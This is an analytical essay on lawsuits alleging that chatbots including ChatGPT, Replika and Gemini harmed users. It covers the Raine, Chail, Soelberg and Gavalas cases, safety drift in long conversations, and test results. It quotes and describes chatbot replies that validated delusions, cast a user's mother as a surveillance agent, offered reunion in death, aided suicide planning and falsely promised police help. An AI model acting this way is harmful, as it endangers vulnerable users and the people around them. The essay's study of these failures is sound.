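The ban on helping with suicide stayed in place throughout. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the example answer to a question about suicide methods is an apology, a refusal and the start of a referral. The 2025 version adds a hotline number to the referral. It gives the ban "platform" authority, so neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can override it. The instruction to keep the conversation going has only "user" authority, so the ban should take precedence where the two conflict.

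In February 2025, OpenAI's self-harm rule had the same platform authority as its copyright rule. The lawyers argue that OpenAI had demoted self-harm below copyright, so that ChatGPT had to refuse requests that violated copyright but only take care with self-harm. They are right that self-harm was not on the list headed "disallowed content" and appeared instead in a section on risky situations. But that section contains both a ban and a separate instruction to "try" to prevent imminent harm, which applies in addition to the ban.

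They also seem to overstate how strict the 2022 guidelines were. The passage they quote requires the assistant to refuse requests for "inappropriate content", which includes content that promotes or depicts self-harm. A boy who writes that he feels hopeless isn't obviously requesting such content, though the guidelines may still have led ChatGPT to refuse those conversations in practice.

The instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" did reflect a real choice. OpenAI's examples show what it was meant to prevent: a user writes that he might kill himself, and in one of the bad replies the model says it is uncomfortable and suggests another subject. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts could easily take that as rejection. But a model that never ends a conversation may keep replying for hours to someone whose danger is growing, and the rule doesn't specify when a human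 should take over. The family's argument is strongest here because it rests only on the claim that more conversation meant more opportunities for harm, not on any change to the ban.

The dates fit the allegation less well. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, although parts of it came from documents already used in training. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes it as a draft that reflected existing practice and would guide future work. Publishing it did not immediately change ChatGPT. The February 2025 revision cannot explain how the method assistance began, because the lawyers date that to January. The revision might have made the later replies worse, but OpenAI said in it that its released models did not yet fully follow the rules. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when, or how much, the new text affected the model Raine was using.

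In the original complaint, from August 2025, the lawyers had instead described OpenAI's specifications as designed to prevent "the very harm that killed Adam Raine", a phrase missing from the October version. Both descriptions could be partly right, since one rule can forbid help with suicide methods while another makes that help harder to avoid. Still, many of the quoted replies broke the written rules. OpenAI had told its models not to enable self-harm or normalize harmful behavior, and ChatGPT allegedly did both. The larger question is why a model trained to follow such rules would stop following them.

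### How earlier messages could weaken the safeguards

Drift means that the probability of an unsafe reply, given the conversation so far, rises as the conversation gets longer, even when the user's requests stay equally risky. Several features of the technology could cause drift.

One reason length can matter is that the model tends to continue the tone of its own earlier replies, so a sudden refusal is less likely after fifty warm ones. It also tends to continue their content. Once it has partly answered a dangerous question, a slightly fuller answer is a small step, though the same answer would have been a large step from a first message about geometry.

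Under OpenAI's February 2025 rules, lower-ranking content, "including its own previous messages", should not affect how the assistant interprets higher-ranking rules. But the model receives these rules either as text, like the conversation and its own past replies, or as habits from training. It has no separate part that keeps the rules fixed as the conversation changes, so whether it still follows them at message 500 depends on how well it was trained to do so.

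Training may not have prepared ChatGPT to respond well late in a long conversation. The examples of suicidal users in both versions of the Model Spec each contain one user message and one reply. They show how to respond when someone first mentions suicide, but not when a user has mentioned it every night for a month and has already received the hotline number many times. A model's training involves more than the examples in a published document, but if the training data looked similar, ChatGPT could have learned the right response to a first disclosure without learning that the same response still applied much later.

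Long conversations can also push early warning signs out of the context window. OpenAI notes in its February 2025 rules that ChatGPT's software then prioritizes the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A reply would then be unsafe because the model lacked context, which is a different problem from the context influencing the model so much that it continues a harmful pattern. The two problems would need different remedies, since more memory could help with lost warnings but could also make an established tone even more persistent.

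The effect of length is harder to assess in Raine's case because his seven months of ChatGPT use were spread across separate chats. Each new chat starts with a mostly empty context. ChatGPT's memory feature, which the lawyers say was on by default, could carry saved details from one chat to the next, and perhaps some of the established familiarity. But the complaints do not show where in its chat each harmful reply came. A reply in April could have come near the start of a new chat or 400 messages into one, and drift is a plausible explanation only in the second case.

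### What OpenAI admitted and what tests have shown

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. The amended complaint quotes a passage in which OpenAI said that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. Its example was a chatbot that points to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long time, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

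OpenAI's statement is important evidence because the company has access to the models and the logs, and had an obvious interest in not making it. It is also vague, since it gave no failure rates and no conversation length at which the problem begins. OpenAI did not say that drift caused the replies to Raine, and the phrase "eventually offer an answer" would also fit a chatbot whose failure rate never changed.

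The Raines' lawyers cite results from the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. They say GPT-4o scored 100% for safe handling of requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when the tests had several rounds of conversation. They argue that OpenAI had tested the model in a way that hid the danger of long conversations.

The fall is large, and a company that relied only on the first test would have badly misjudged its product. But the two scores don't measure drift directly. The lawyers don't say that both tests used the same requests, so the second set may have been harder. The scoring method could also explain the fall. If each test conversation had ten replies and a single unsafe reply counted as a failure, a constant 3% chance of an unsafe reply would make about 26% of conversations fail. That is almost exactly the reported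 figure, without any drift. If the testers scored only the last reply, this explanation would not work and drift would be more likely.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, published tests in November 2025 with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine. Testers posing as teenagers talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots generally responded appropriately in short exchanges that mentioned suicide or self-harm explicitly. They did much worse in longer conversations, which were closer to how teenagers talk, because they missed signs of mental illness that appeared gradually or were distracted from them.

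These tests are more realistic than single prompts, and they suggest that the problem extends beyond one company. But the longer conversations were also less explicit. A chatbot might miss scattered hints because the conversation is long, or because it is bad at connecting hints even in a short one. Many of Raine's messages, however, were as explicit as the ones the chatbots handled well in short exchanges. All four products are general assistants, so the tests cannot show whether companion apps deteriorate faster.

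### Drift or more chances to fail?

Even a chatbot that never drifts will probably fail a user who talks to it for long enough. Suppose that every reply has the same 0.1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. The chance that one reply is safe is 0.999, and the chance that *n* replies are all safe is 0.999ⁿ. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

For 1,000 replies this comes to about 63%. The table compares this chatbot with one that drifts, whose chance of an unsafe reply rises steadily from about 0.1% at the start to 1% at the thousandth.

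| Replies so far | Chance of at least one unsafe reply, no drift | Chance of at least one unsafe reply, with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 300 | 26% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99% |

Both columns rise, so finding unsafe replies in long conversations doesn't show which kind of chatbot produced them, and a single case is even weaker evidence. The two kinds differ in how many unsafe replies to expect and where they fall. Over 1,000 replies, the chatbot without drift would produce one unsafe reply on average, equally likely to come at any point. The chatbot with drift would produce about five and a half, with about 70% of them in the last 500 replies.

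The Raine extracts contain many alleged failures, clustered in March and April. That looks more like the second pattern, but it is weak evidence for drift. Raine sent more messages in those months, and more of them may have been about suicide. His questions were also more specific, which would have made them harder to handle safely even for a chatbot with stable safeguards. The replies also aren't independent, because one unsafe answer invites a follow-up question that makes another unsafe answer more likely. This last effect is a form of drift, but it could begin after three messages as easily as after 300.

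The remedies depend on which explanation is right. If the failure rate is constant, limiting conversation length achieves little when the user can open a new one, and the company has to make every reply safer. If the rate rises within a conversation, starting a new conversation or repeating the safety instructions at intervals could help a great deal. If the cause is a change in the user's requests, the company needs to notice that the user is getting worse, which may require looking across many chats.

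An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would put the same risky message at the start of a conversation, after 50 messages and after 500, then generate many replies at each point and have clinicians rate them without knowing which point they came from. In some conversations the earlier messages would be about schoolwork, and in others they would be about the user's despair. If replies became less safe after 500 messages about schoolwork, length alone would be part of the cause. If they became less safe only after 500 messages about despair, the cause would be the conversation's content.

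Such an experiment would have to be large, because serious failures may be rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 23,500 replies at each point. A test with a few dozen conversations could miss that doubling.

Logs from real users would also help if they recorded each reply's position in the conversation, the text available to the model at that point, and how dangerous the request was. Comparing early and late replies to the same person would be better than comparing long conversations with short ones, because people who talk to a chatbot about suicide for hours probably differ from those who stop after five minutes.

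OpenAI could also run a version of the experiment on the Raine case, if it still has the model from spring 2025. It could submit his most dangerous questions with their original history, then with no history, then with an equally long history about homework. If the model gave unsafe answers with no history, drift was not needed to produce them. If it answered safely with no history but unsafely with the original history, that would be strong evidence that the earlier conversation had weakened the safeguards.

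The companion cases also involved long conversations, so length alone does not distinguish the Raine case. Unsafe replies do not always require a long conversation either, since Vice's reporters obtained method information from Chai in a brief test. After months of use, Dany still usually tried to dissuade Setzer when he mentioned suicide explicitly, which is some evidence that its replies had not become less safe in general.

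The two kinds of product could still differ in how many users experience a failure, because some users receive far more replies than others. A devoted user of a companion app may receive thousands of replies in a month, while someone who asks a general assistant for help with an essay may receive ten. Even if both products failed at the same rate per reply, the companion user would be far more likely to see at least one failure. Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March, so his exposure was like that of a companion app user, even though ChatGPT was sold as a general assistant.

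## Did Replika and ChatGPT respond differently to delusions?

Jaswant Singh Chail asked his Replika companion whether he was mad, and Stein-Erik Soelberg asked ChatGPT to tell him if he was crazy. Both chatbots reassured them. Most of the other published replies differ. Replika's character went along with a plan Chail had already made, and at times pleaded with him to live. ChatGPT gave Soelberg new reasons for his suspicions and directed those suspicions at real people, including the mother he later killed.

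It is harder to say how much of this difference comes from the products, because the two men wanted different things from their chatbots.

### Chail and "Sarai"

Chail began planning his attack months before he joined Replika. He told a psychiatrist that in early 2021 he had decided to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians at Amritsar under British rule. He also came to see himself as a Sith, one of the villains of *Star Wars*. During those months he applied to several military and police forces, and he later accepted that some of the applications were to get close to the royal family. He bought a crossbow on November 9, joined Replika and created a companion called Sarai on December 2, and took a train to Windsor three weeks later.

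The app therefore did not give him the idea or the weapon, but the chats that Mr Justice Hilliard quotes or summarizes in his sentencing remarks show what it may have added. On December 5 Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. On December 13 he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

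Some of Sarai's other replies discouraged Chail's delusions or his talk of dying. On December 11 Chail said he would probably die once he had achieved his purpose. Sarai answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. When he suggested a week later that it loved him only because of its programming, it called itself "a robot through and through", but the next day it told him their love was real. On December 24 he said he would die the following day. Sarai said it would never let that happen, yet agreed that they would be united in death.

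Sarai objected to Chail's own death, but none of the judge's extracts shows it objecting to killing the Queen, even though Chail wrote on December 17 that he believed his purpose was to assassinate her. Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot appeared to have encouraged him or might have strengthened his intentions, so the messages the judge left out were probably not much better.

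Replika's replies may have been inconsistent for a simple technical reason. If its model had the small context window typical of 2021, the December 11 conversation had probably dropped out of the model's input by December 22, so Replika's earlier objection could no longer affect its replies.

One of the objections may still have mattered. Chail told police in February 2022 that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, realized that he was not a killer, and came out. His account may be unreliable, because he gave it while facing prosecution and before starting antipsychotic medication, and he had twice told the arresting officer that he was there to kill the Queen. But the message he described is in the chat record, and the judge accepted that remembering it led him to abandon the plan. If a chatbot's message could help stop him two weeks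 later, other messages may also have helped him get that far.

The psychiatrists broadly agreed that Chail was isolated and had symptoms of depression, but they disagreed about whether he was psychotic, meaning that he had lost contact with reality. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had each been in charge of his care at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he was. Brown added that Chail's loneliness and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement from the chatbot. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed and who interviewed Chail for four hours, thought he was not psychotic. In his view, Chail knew that the voices he described were imaginary and that Sarai was an AI, as his question about its programming suggested.

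Blackwood, an experienced psychiatrist reading with hindsight, also found very little evidence of psychosis in the chats themselves. This is a reason to doubt that a chatbot could recognize psychosis from a user's messages.

The judge mostly preferred the other two doctors' opinions. He found that Chail was psychotic by December 25 and might have been as early as September, before he joined Replika. Chail had heard a female voice since childhood, when he said he had suffered sexual abuse, and he believed that the voice and the app were the same person. The judge called his belief that he was reaching an angel through the chatbot delusional, and described his expectation of joining Sarai after death as a significant departure from reality. Chail sometimes tested whether Sarai was real, but the judge found merit in Hafferty's argument that Chail did not accept the results. Chail still felt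 Sarai's presence in the hospital, where he no longer had the app, and this stopped only after he began medication.

The judge nevertheless held that Chail's responsibility was significant, because Chail had conceived the plan before he became ill. The judge reduced each of the three sentences by about a sixth for mental disorder, before applying the discount for pleading guilty. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's messages.

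Replika contributed most clearly to the part of Chail's plan that involved his own death. He told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife had been "quite a big motivating factor". The app had taken over a role that already existed in his inner life, and it replied to him in text.

### Soelberg and "Bobby"

No court has weighed the evidence about Soelberg. The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) is the fullest account of his chats. It draws on nearly 23 hours of videos he posted of himself scrolling through the chats. Soelberg chose what to post and was unlikely to include replies that contradicted him.

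He had been unwell for years. After his divorce in 2018 he moved in with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. Police reports from then on describe alcoholism, suicide attempts and complaints that he had threatened to harm himself or others. Adams told friends she wanted him to move out. In December 2024 he told an old friend he had a connection to the divine, and ended the friendship when the friend would not accept the claim. He had been posting videos about chatbots since October, but the newspaper dates the increasingly delusional chats to May 2025.

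That month Soelberg asked ChatGPT to help him find signs that his phone was tapped, and it told him he was right to feel watched. In July he became suspicious of the new packaging on a bottle of vodka. He said he might sound like he was exaggerating, and asked ChatGPT if he was crazy. ChatGPT dismissed his doubt, telling him that he was not crazy and that the packaging fitted a "covert, plausible-deniability style kill attempt".

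ChatGPT also wrote him a "clinical cognitive profile" that rated his risk of delusion near zero. He said in a video that he had wanted an objective third party's opinion. When he uploaded a receipt for Chinese food and asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages, its reply listed supposed references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demon.

The clearest example is a set of exchanges about a printer. Soelberg shared the printer with his mother and thought it was detecting him because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT told him to disconnect it, move it to another room and watch how she reacted. It said that if she got angry at once, he should write down the time, her words and the intensity. It added that "whether complicit or unaware", she was protecting something. In another reply, about her anger when he shut the printer off, it called her response disproportionate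 and typical of someone "protecting a surveillance asset".

As a test of whether she was spying on him, this was worthless. Evidence should change the odds of a belief according to a simple rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

A woman may well be annoyed when her son unplugs her printer and takes it away, whether or not she is spying on him. If the chance of annoyance is 70% in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her anger is not evidence of spying, but ChatGPT treated it as evidence. Such mistakes add up quickly. If a man starts with a suspicion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and ten harmless events each double the odds in his mind, he ends up thinking it about as likely as not. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that, according to the Adams estate's complaint, ChatGPT told Soelberg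 he had survived "over 10" attempts on his life.

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT identified other people as enemies. Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions* lists a woman who had been on one date with him, a delivery driver, a telephone company employee, police officers and emergency technicians. If that is accurate, ChatGPT cast suspicion even on the people most likely to come to the house in a crisis.

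ChatGPT did once suggest that he contact emergency services, after he said that his mother and one of her friends had tried to drug him through his car's air vents. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT encouraged him to seek help from outside professionals, while the estate says that it never suggested a mental health professional. The one suggestion that the Wall Street Journal found is consistent with both statements. But ChatGPT had also told him that it believed him, and a study that only counted referrals would score this reply as a success even though it treated the poisoning as real.

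It is uncertain whether ChatGPT started any of these beliefs. Hagens Berman's page on *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, the suit by Soelberg's own estate, includes a chat in which he wrote that he had "kept resisting" ChatGPT's claims that he was a genius with divine powers of observation. ChatGPT replied that, of a thousand people on a street, only he would stop, study the equipment overhead and connect it to a "divine directive". So ChatGPT seems to have pressed the idea on him more than once. But he had told his friend about the divine the previous December, and the estate's lawyers themselves write that he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world that ChatGPT expanded.

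### How stored memory kept the story going

By the summer of 2025, Soelberg was calling ChatGPT "Bobby". A screenshot he posted appears to show the notes ChatGPT had saved about him. They describe Bobby Zenith, an approachable man in a baseball shirt and a backward cap, whose eyes "hint at hidden knowledge".

With this note in the model's input, a new conversation could begin with the character already in place. As one of ChatGPT's replies accurately said, Soelberg had "created a companion" for himself, roughly as Replika's designers do for their users.

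Memory can also carry a delusion from one chat to the next. If saved notes record that a user is under surveillance, the model will probably interpret the next odd receipt as further evidence of it. Sarai's replies contradicted one another from day to day, and one contradiction gave Chail a reason to stop. Bobby's replies were much more consistent, judging by the public chats. It is unclear how much memory contributed to this, because the newspaper could not tell whether Soelberg had also turned on the setting that lets ChatGPT draw on all past conversations, and because he could have restarted the story himself each time.

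### OpenAI's response and the missing chats

OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was still improving how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to distress. In October 2025, it said GPT-5 gave 39% fewer "undesired answers" in difficult mental health conversations than GPT-4o, the model Soelberg had used. OpenAI had made some changes to reduce sycophancy before Soelberg's conversations, but they did not solve the problem in his case.

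The Adams estate says that OpenAI refused to hand over the complete chat logs on grounds of confidentiality, and alleges in its complaint that this is part of a pattern of concealment. Protecting a dead man's private thoughts is a reasonable concern, but OpenAI has also made a claim about what ChatGPT told Soelberg, and outsiders cannot properly check it without the logs. Access to OpenAI's logs matters more here than in the Raine case, where the parents found their son's conversations on his devices. The messages from Soelberg's last days could show whether he told ChatGPT what he was going to do.

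Both lawsuits are still open. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal suit because it was so similar to the Adams estate's. His ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true. He pointed out that encouraging delusions that lead to another person's death is not necessarily the same wrong as encouraging delusions that lead to the user's suicide. A company might know about one risk and not the other.

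### The replies side by side

| | Replika's replies to Chail | ChatGPT's replies to Soelberg |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance of sanity | Did not think him mad, delusional or insecure | Said he was not crazy and put his risk of delusion near zero |
| A special mission | Reassured him about acting early, but said his purpose was to live | Said he had divine gifts and that his enemies feared his success |
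| Naming of enemies | None in the judge's extracts | His mother, a delivery driver, police officers and others |
| A bond beyond death | Agreed that they would be united in death | "With you to the last breath and beyond" |
| The user's stated plan to kill | Told it that he meant to assassinate the Queen | None in the public chats |

Replika and ChatGPT responded most alike when they reassured the men that they were sane. Each man asked directly and got the answer he presumably hoped for. But Chail was asking a Replika partner that had declared love for him, and most people would discount such an answer a little. ChatGPT, which people use to look up facts, gave Soelberg a document that looked like a clinical assessment, and he told his viewers it was an objective opinion.

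Replika and ChatGPT differed most in whether they named enemies. Part of this difference may come from the users. Chail had chosen his target long before he met Sarai, and in the published extracts he asks for love and approval. Soelberg kept bringing ChatGPT ambiguous objects and asking what they meant. A companion character might also have named enemies if Soelberg had asked it to decode a receipt. Chail's journal contains one hint that Sarai influenced his choice of place. He wrote that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle, but he also heard Sarai's voice outside the app, so the entry does not show that the chatbot wrote this.

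ChatGPT promised Soelberg a bond beyond death, but the evidence for this is easy to overstate. The words in the table come from the newspaper's review of his public chats, and they were a reply to his suggestion that he and Bobby might be together in the afterlife. In one of his last videos, he told the chatbot that they would be together "in another life" and would be best friends again, but the newspaper does not print the reply. *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports the estate's claim that he died hoping to reunite with the chatbot. That may be right, but he made the remark about another life more than three weeks before he died.

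The promise still shows that a general assistant, not only a companion app, can offer company after death. Collins and colleagues report that Soelberg and Bobby, the chatbot, also professed love for each other, though he mostly called it a friend. ChatGPT promised to be with Soelberg whatever happened, but it did not present death as the way to be together. The public chats contain nothing like Eliza's question to Pierre about whether he still wanted to join it. Sarai's reply on December 24 was more dangerous than ChatGPT's promise because Chail had just said when he expected to die.

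### Violence toward other people

Soelberg and Chail are the only two users in the five central cases who endangered someone else, and their chatbots failed in different ways. Chail named his intended victim in the chat eight days before he reached her home. A filter for explicit threats could have flagged this, and a person reviewing the conversation could have called the police, although the reviewer might reasonably have wondered whether Chail, who called himself a Sith assassin, was playing a game. Soelberg made no threat in the public chats. The warning sign was in ChatGPT's replies, which repeatedly described a real woman who lived with him as part of a plot to harm him. To catch that, OpenAI would have needed to monitor what ChatGPT wrote about other people as well as what the user said he would do.

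Adams also had no way to protect herself. According to the complaint, she never used ChatGPT and did not know how it was responding to her son. On-screen warnings, parental controls and hotline numbers reach the user, so they would not have reached her.

Later suits against OpenAI make similar allegations. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed by the same law firm as the Adams suit, a woman says that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegation that he used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports that called her abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. These reports resemble the cognitive profile that ChatGPT wrote for Soelberg, in that both allegedly made a false belief look like a professional finding.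 Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a personalized plan for killing him. Nobody has shown that kind of practical help for violence in Soelberg's chats.

In another case, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known would be fairly strong in the Adams case if the unpublished chats contain no threats, but weak in a case where the user had written in the chat whom he meant to kill.

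### Is accepting a fiction the same as confirming a false fact?

One could say that Sarai accepted a fiction while ChatGPT confirmed false claims, and that these are different behaviors. The best argument for this view is that the truth of their statements depends on different things. Sarai's love existed only in the conversation, and in the game of make-believe that Voinea and colleagues describe, saying "our love is real" is part of the game. ChatGPT's false statements were about objects in Soelberg's house and a woman who lived there. Whether a printer records people does not depend on what anyone says about it. Soelberg had also asked for an objective opinion, which people do not normally want from a character in a story.

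The two also seem to need different corrections. A companion can break character and tell the user that it is a program and that nobody will be waiting for him after death. The same reminder would not have helped much with Soelberg's beliefs about the printer. He could have accepted that Bobby was only software and still believed its analysis, perhaps even more firmly, since people often think of machines as impartial.

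The best argument on the other side is that a language model has no separate mode for fiction. A chatbot should accept and build on a user's premise when he is writing a spy thriller, but doing so is terrible when he believes he is living in one, and his messages can look much the same in both cases. Chail borrowed his identity from *Star Wars*, and Soelberg called himself a glitch in *The Matrix*, a film about people who unknowingly live in a simulated world. ChatGPT's talk of glyphs and covert assassination attempts reads like a thriller, and the model may in effect have been writing one. When Chail asked about his sanity, he was asking about the real world, but Sarai answered as a character in a romance. On this view, both chatbots made the same mistake of continuing a story that the user believed was true.

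The argument for a single behavior is convincing for the reassurance and for the bond beyond death, where the two products gave nearly the same answers to nearly the same questions. It also fits the judge's finding about Chail, who believed he was speaking to an angel and so was not role-playing, even though Replika presented Sarai's replies as fiction.

Agreement alone explains the printer case less well, because ChatGPT also told the user to move the printer and record his mother's reaction. This took skills people want from a general assistant, such as examining a document, weighing evidence, designing a test and writing up the result. Applying those skills to a delusion made a private suspicion look like the result of an investigation. Nothing in the Chail record resembles this, but Sarai, Chail's Replika companion, almost certainly ran on a much weaker model. A companion app with a model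 as capable as GPT-4o could probably have done the same.

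## Do the behaviors still divide by product when later cases are counted?

Later cases weaken the rough division by product seen in the five central cases. In those five, companion characters spoke of reunion in death, while ChatGPT allegedly gave one user practical help with a suicide plan and told another that his mother might be protecting a surveillance device. But in March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini, a general assistant like ChatGPT, had acted as his son's wife and told the son that they could be together only if he died. Two other behaviors, separating users from other people and failing to bring in help, had already appeared on both kinds of product.

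### The five cases side by side

In the table, "documented" means a judge or a journalist who read the chats has quoted or described the behavior. "Alleged" means the evidence is a lawsuit or a secondhand description. "Absent" means the public record does not show the behavior, and "contradicted" means something in the record counts against it. Asterisks mark the doubtful cells.

| Behavior | Chail (Replika) | "Pierre" (Chai) | Setzer (Character.AI) | Raine (ChatGPT) | Soelberg (ChatGPT) |
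|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic encouragement | Documented | Documented | Documented* | Absent | Alleged* |
| Method assistance | Absent | Alleged* | Absent | Alleged | Absent |
| Delusion validation | Documented | Absent* | Absent* | Absent* | Documented |
| Separation from other people | Absent | Documented | Alleged | Alleged | Documented |
| Missing crisis referral | Absent* | Absent* | Contradicted* | Contradicted | Contradicted* |

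Romantic encouragement comes closest to dividing by product. Dany's words to Setzer are on record, but it is unclear whether they were an invitation to die or part of a romantic story. ChatGPT promised Soelberg that it would be with him after death, and his mother's estate says he died hoping for that, but in the public chats ChatGPT does not present death as the way for them to be together.

Method assistance divides less clearly by product than it seems to. The claim about Pierre rests on one researcher's description of his chats, but Vice's reporters got information about suicide methods from the same app soon afterward.

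Three cells in the delusion row are doubtful. Pierre thought his own sacrifice might help save the planet, but no doctor is on record as calling this a delusion, and Eliza's answer is unpublished. Setzer may have believed that he could enter the world of his story, but no published message shows Dany confirming it. The plaintiffs' memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in all eight cases it summarizes, including Raine's, but the phrase looks like a standard label. The lawyers who wrote the memorandum no longer represented Raine's parents, and the extracts that his parents' lawyers quote are about despair and planning, not false beliefs.

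### Separation from other people

Replies that set the user against family or friends appear in four of the five cases, though the chatbots played different roles. Eliza and Dany wrote as jealous lovers. ChatGPT wrote to Raine as a confidant who knew him better than his brother did, and to Soelberg as an investigator who suspected his mother.

These replies may still share a cause. A chatbot's information about the user's family comes only from the user, who often describes them when he is upset, and a sycophantic model will tend to agree with him. Romance adds jealousy, but a chatbot can separate a user from his family without romance. Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024, and their complaint quotes a character replying to a 17-year-old who resented his parents' limits on screen time. The character wrote that it was sometimes not surprised to read of children killing their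 parents after years of abuse. The reply isn't romantic, but like ChatGPT's replies about Soelberg's mother, it treats an ordinary family conflict as something sinister. Character.AI and Google settled the Texas suit in January 2026, along with Garcia's and several others, so no court tested the extract.

Some of these replies could be good advice in another family. A teenager with a violent parent may be right to confide in someone else first. The chatbot can't tell which kind of family a teenager has, so a safer reply would suggest another person to talk to, such as a teacher or a doctor. ChatGPT instead asked Raine to let their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him.

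### Why referrals did not bring help

A missing crisis referral is hard to establish because only a complete log could prove that a chatbot never gave one, while a single published referral would disprove it. Neither the judge's extracts from Chail's chats nor La Libre's extracts from Pierre's include a referral. Chai added its hotline text only after Pierre's death, so he, at least, probably never received one. The other three chat histories contain some kind of referral. Setzer's came from a therapist character, not from Dany. Soelberg's was a suggestion to call emergency services about a poisoning that ChatGPT treated as real.

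In several of these cases, the chatbot gave a referral and then continued the conversation as before. A hotline number helps only if the user calls it, and neither the chatbot nor its maker is known to have alerted anyone who could have intervened in any of the five cases.

Joshua Enneking died in August 2025. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, ChatGPT gave him detailed practical information and told him that describing an imminent plan would lead to police intervention. The suit alleges that he spent hours describing one on the day he died, and that nobody came. If this is accurate, the false promise may have been more dangerous than saying nothing, since someone who thinks help is coming has less reason to call for it. A language model can easily write such a promise because it can describe a plausible safety procedure whether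 or not the company has one.

The page is a summary by his mother's lawyers and does not quote the exchange. (Their summaries should be read with care, since their memorandum to the court gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another.) But the alleged failure is not unique to assistants. Dany also reportedly implied that it would act to stop Setzer, though it had no way to do so.

Another of the settled Character.AI suits alleges something closer to a simple failure to refer a user to help. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023, say that she repeatedly told a character called Hero that she was suicidal and that it never directed her to help. Because the suit was settled, that claim was not tested in court either.

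OpenAI has acknowledged two gaps that could also affect companion apps. In August 2025 it wrote that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because the software that rates messages underestimated how serious they were. It also said it was researching how to make a warning sign in one chat affect the replies in the next. Setzer's separate disclosures to two characters show this second gap on a companion app.

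Alerting someone who knows the user would address a different part of the problem, but alerts can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such a failure after OpenAI introduced safeguards for teenagers.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. According to the complaint, he first used Gemini for ordinary purposes such as help with writing (*Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Gavalas was going through a divorce and also turned to Gemini for comfort (O'Brien, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, 2026). In August 2025 he upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro. He also began talking to the chatbot through a voice mode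 that could respond to the emotion in his voice.

To Vima republished a Wall Street Journal account based on the transcripts and the lawsuit. Gemini began calling Gavalas its husband and said it needed a robotic body so they could truly be together. It sent him to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept one, and he went armed. It also suggested that federal agents were watching him and that he could not trust his father.

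When the plan failed, Gemini told Gavalas that he would have to become a digital being instead, called this the "true and final death" of the man he had been, and set a countdown. Gavalas said repeatedly that he was afraid and worried about his family. Gemini suggested he leave them notes and videos saying he had found a new purpose. He died on October 2, 2025. Daily Citizen's *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges* (2026) reports nearly 5,000 messages since August 25, or about 130 a day.

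This romantic encouragement came from a general assistant and is at least as explicit as Eliza's. The same chats also contain validation of delusions, separation from family and some practical help with a suicide plan. This one case shows that romantic encouragement is not limited to companion apps, but not how often general assistants give it.

Google replied that Gemini was designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. According to Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Gemini also told Gavalas that it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". The transcripts partly support this. Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model role-playing, sometimes tried to end the conversation, and directed him to a hotline a couple of times in their last exchange. But the role-play resumed after the reminders.

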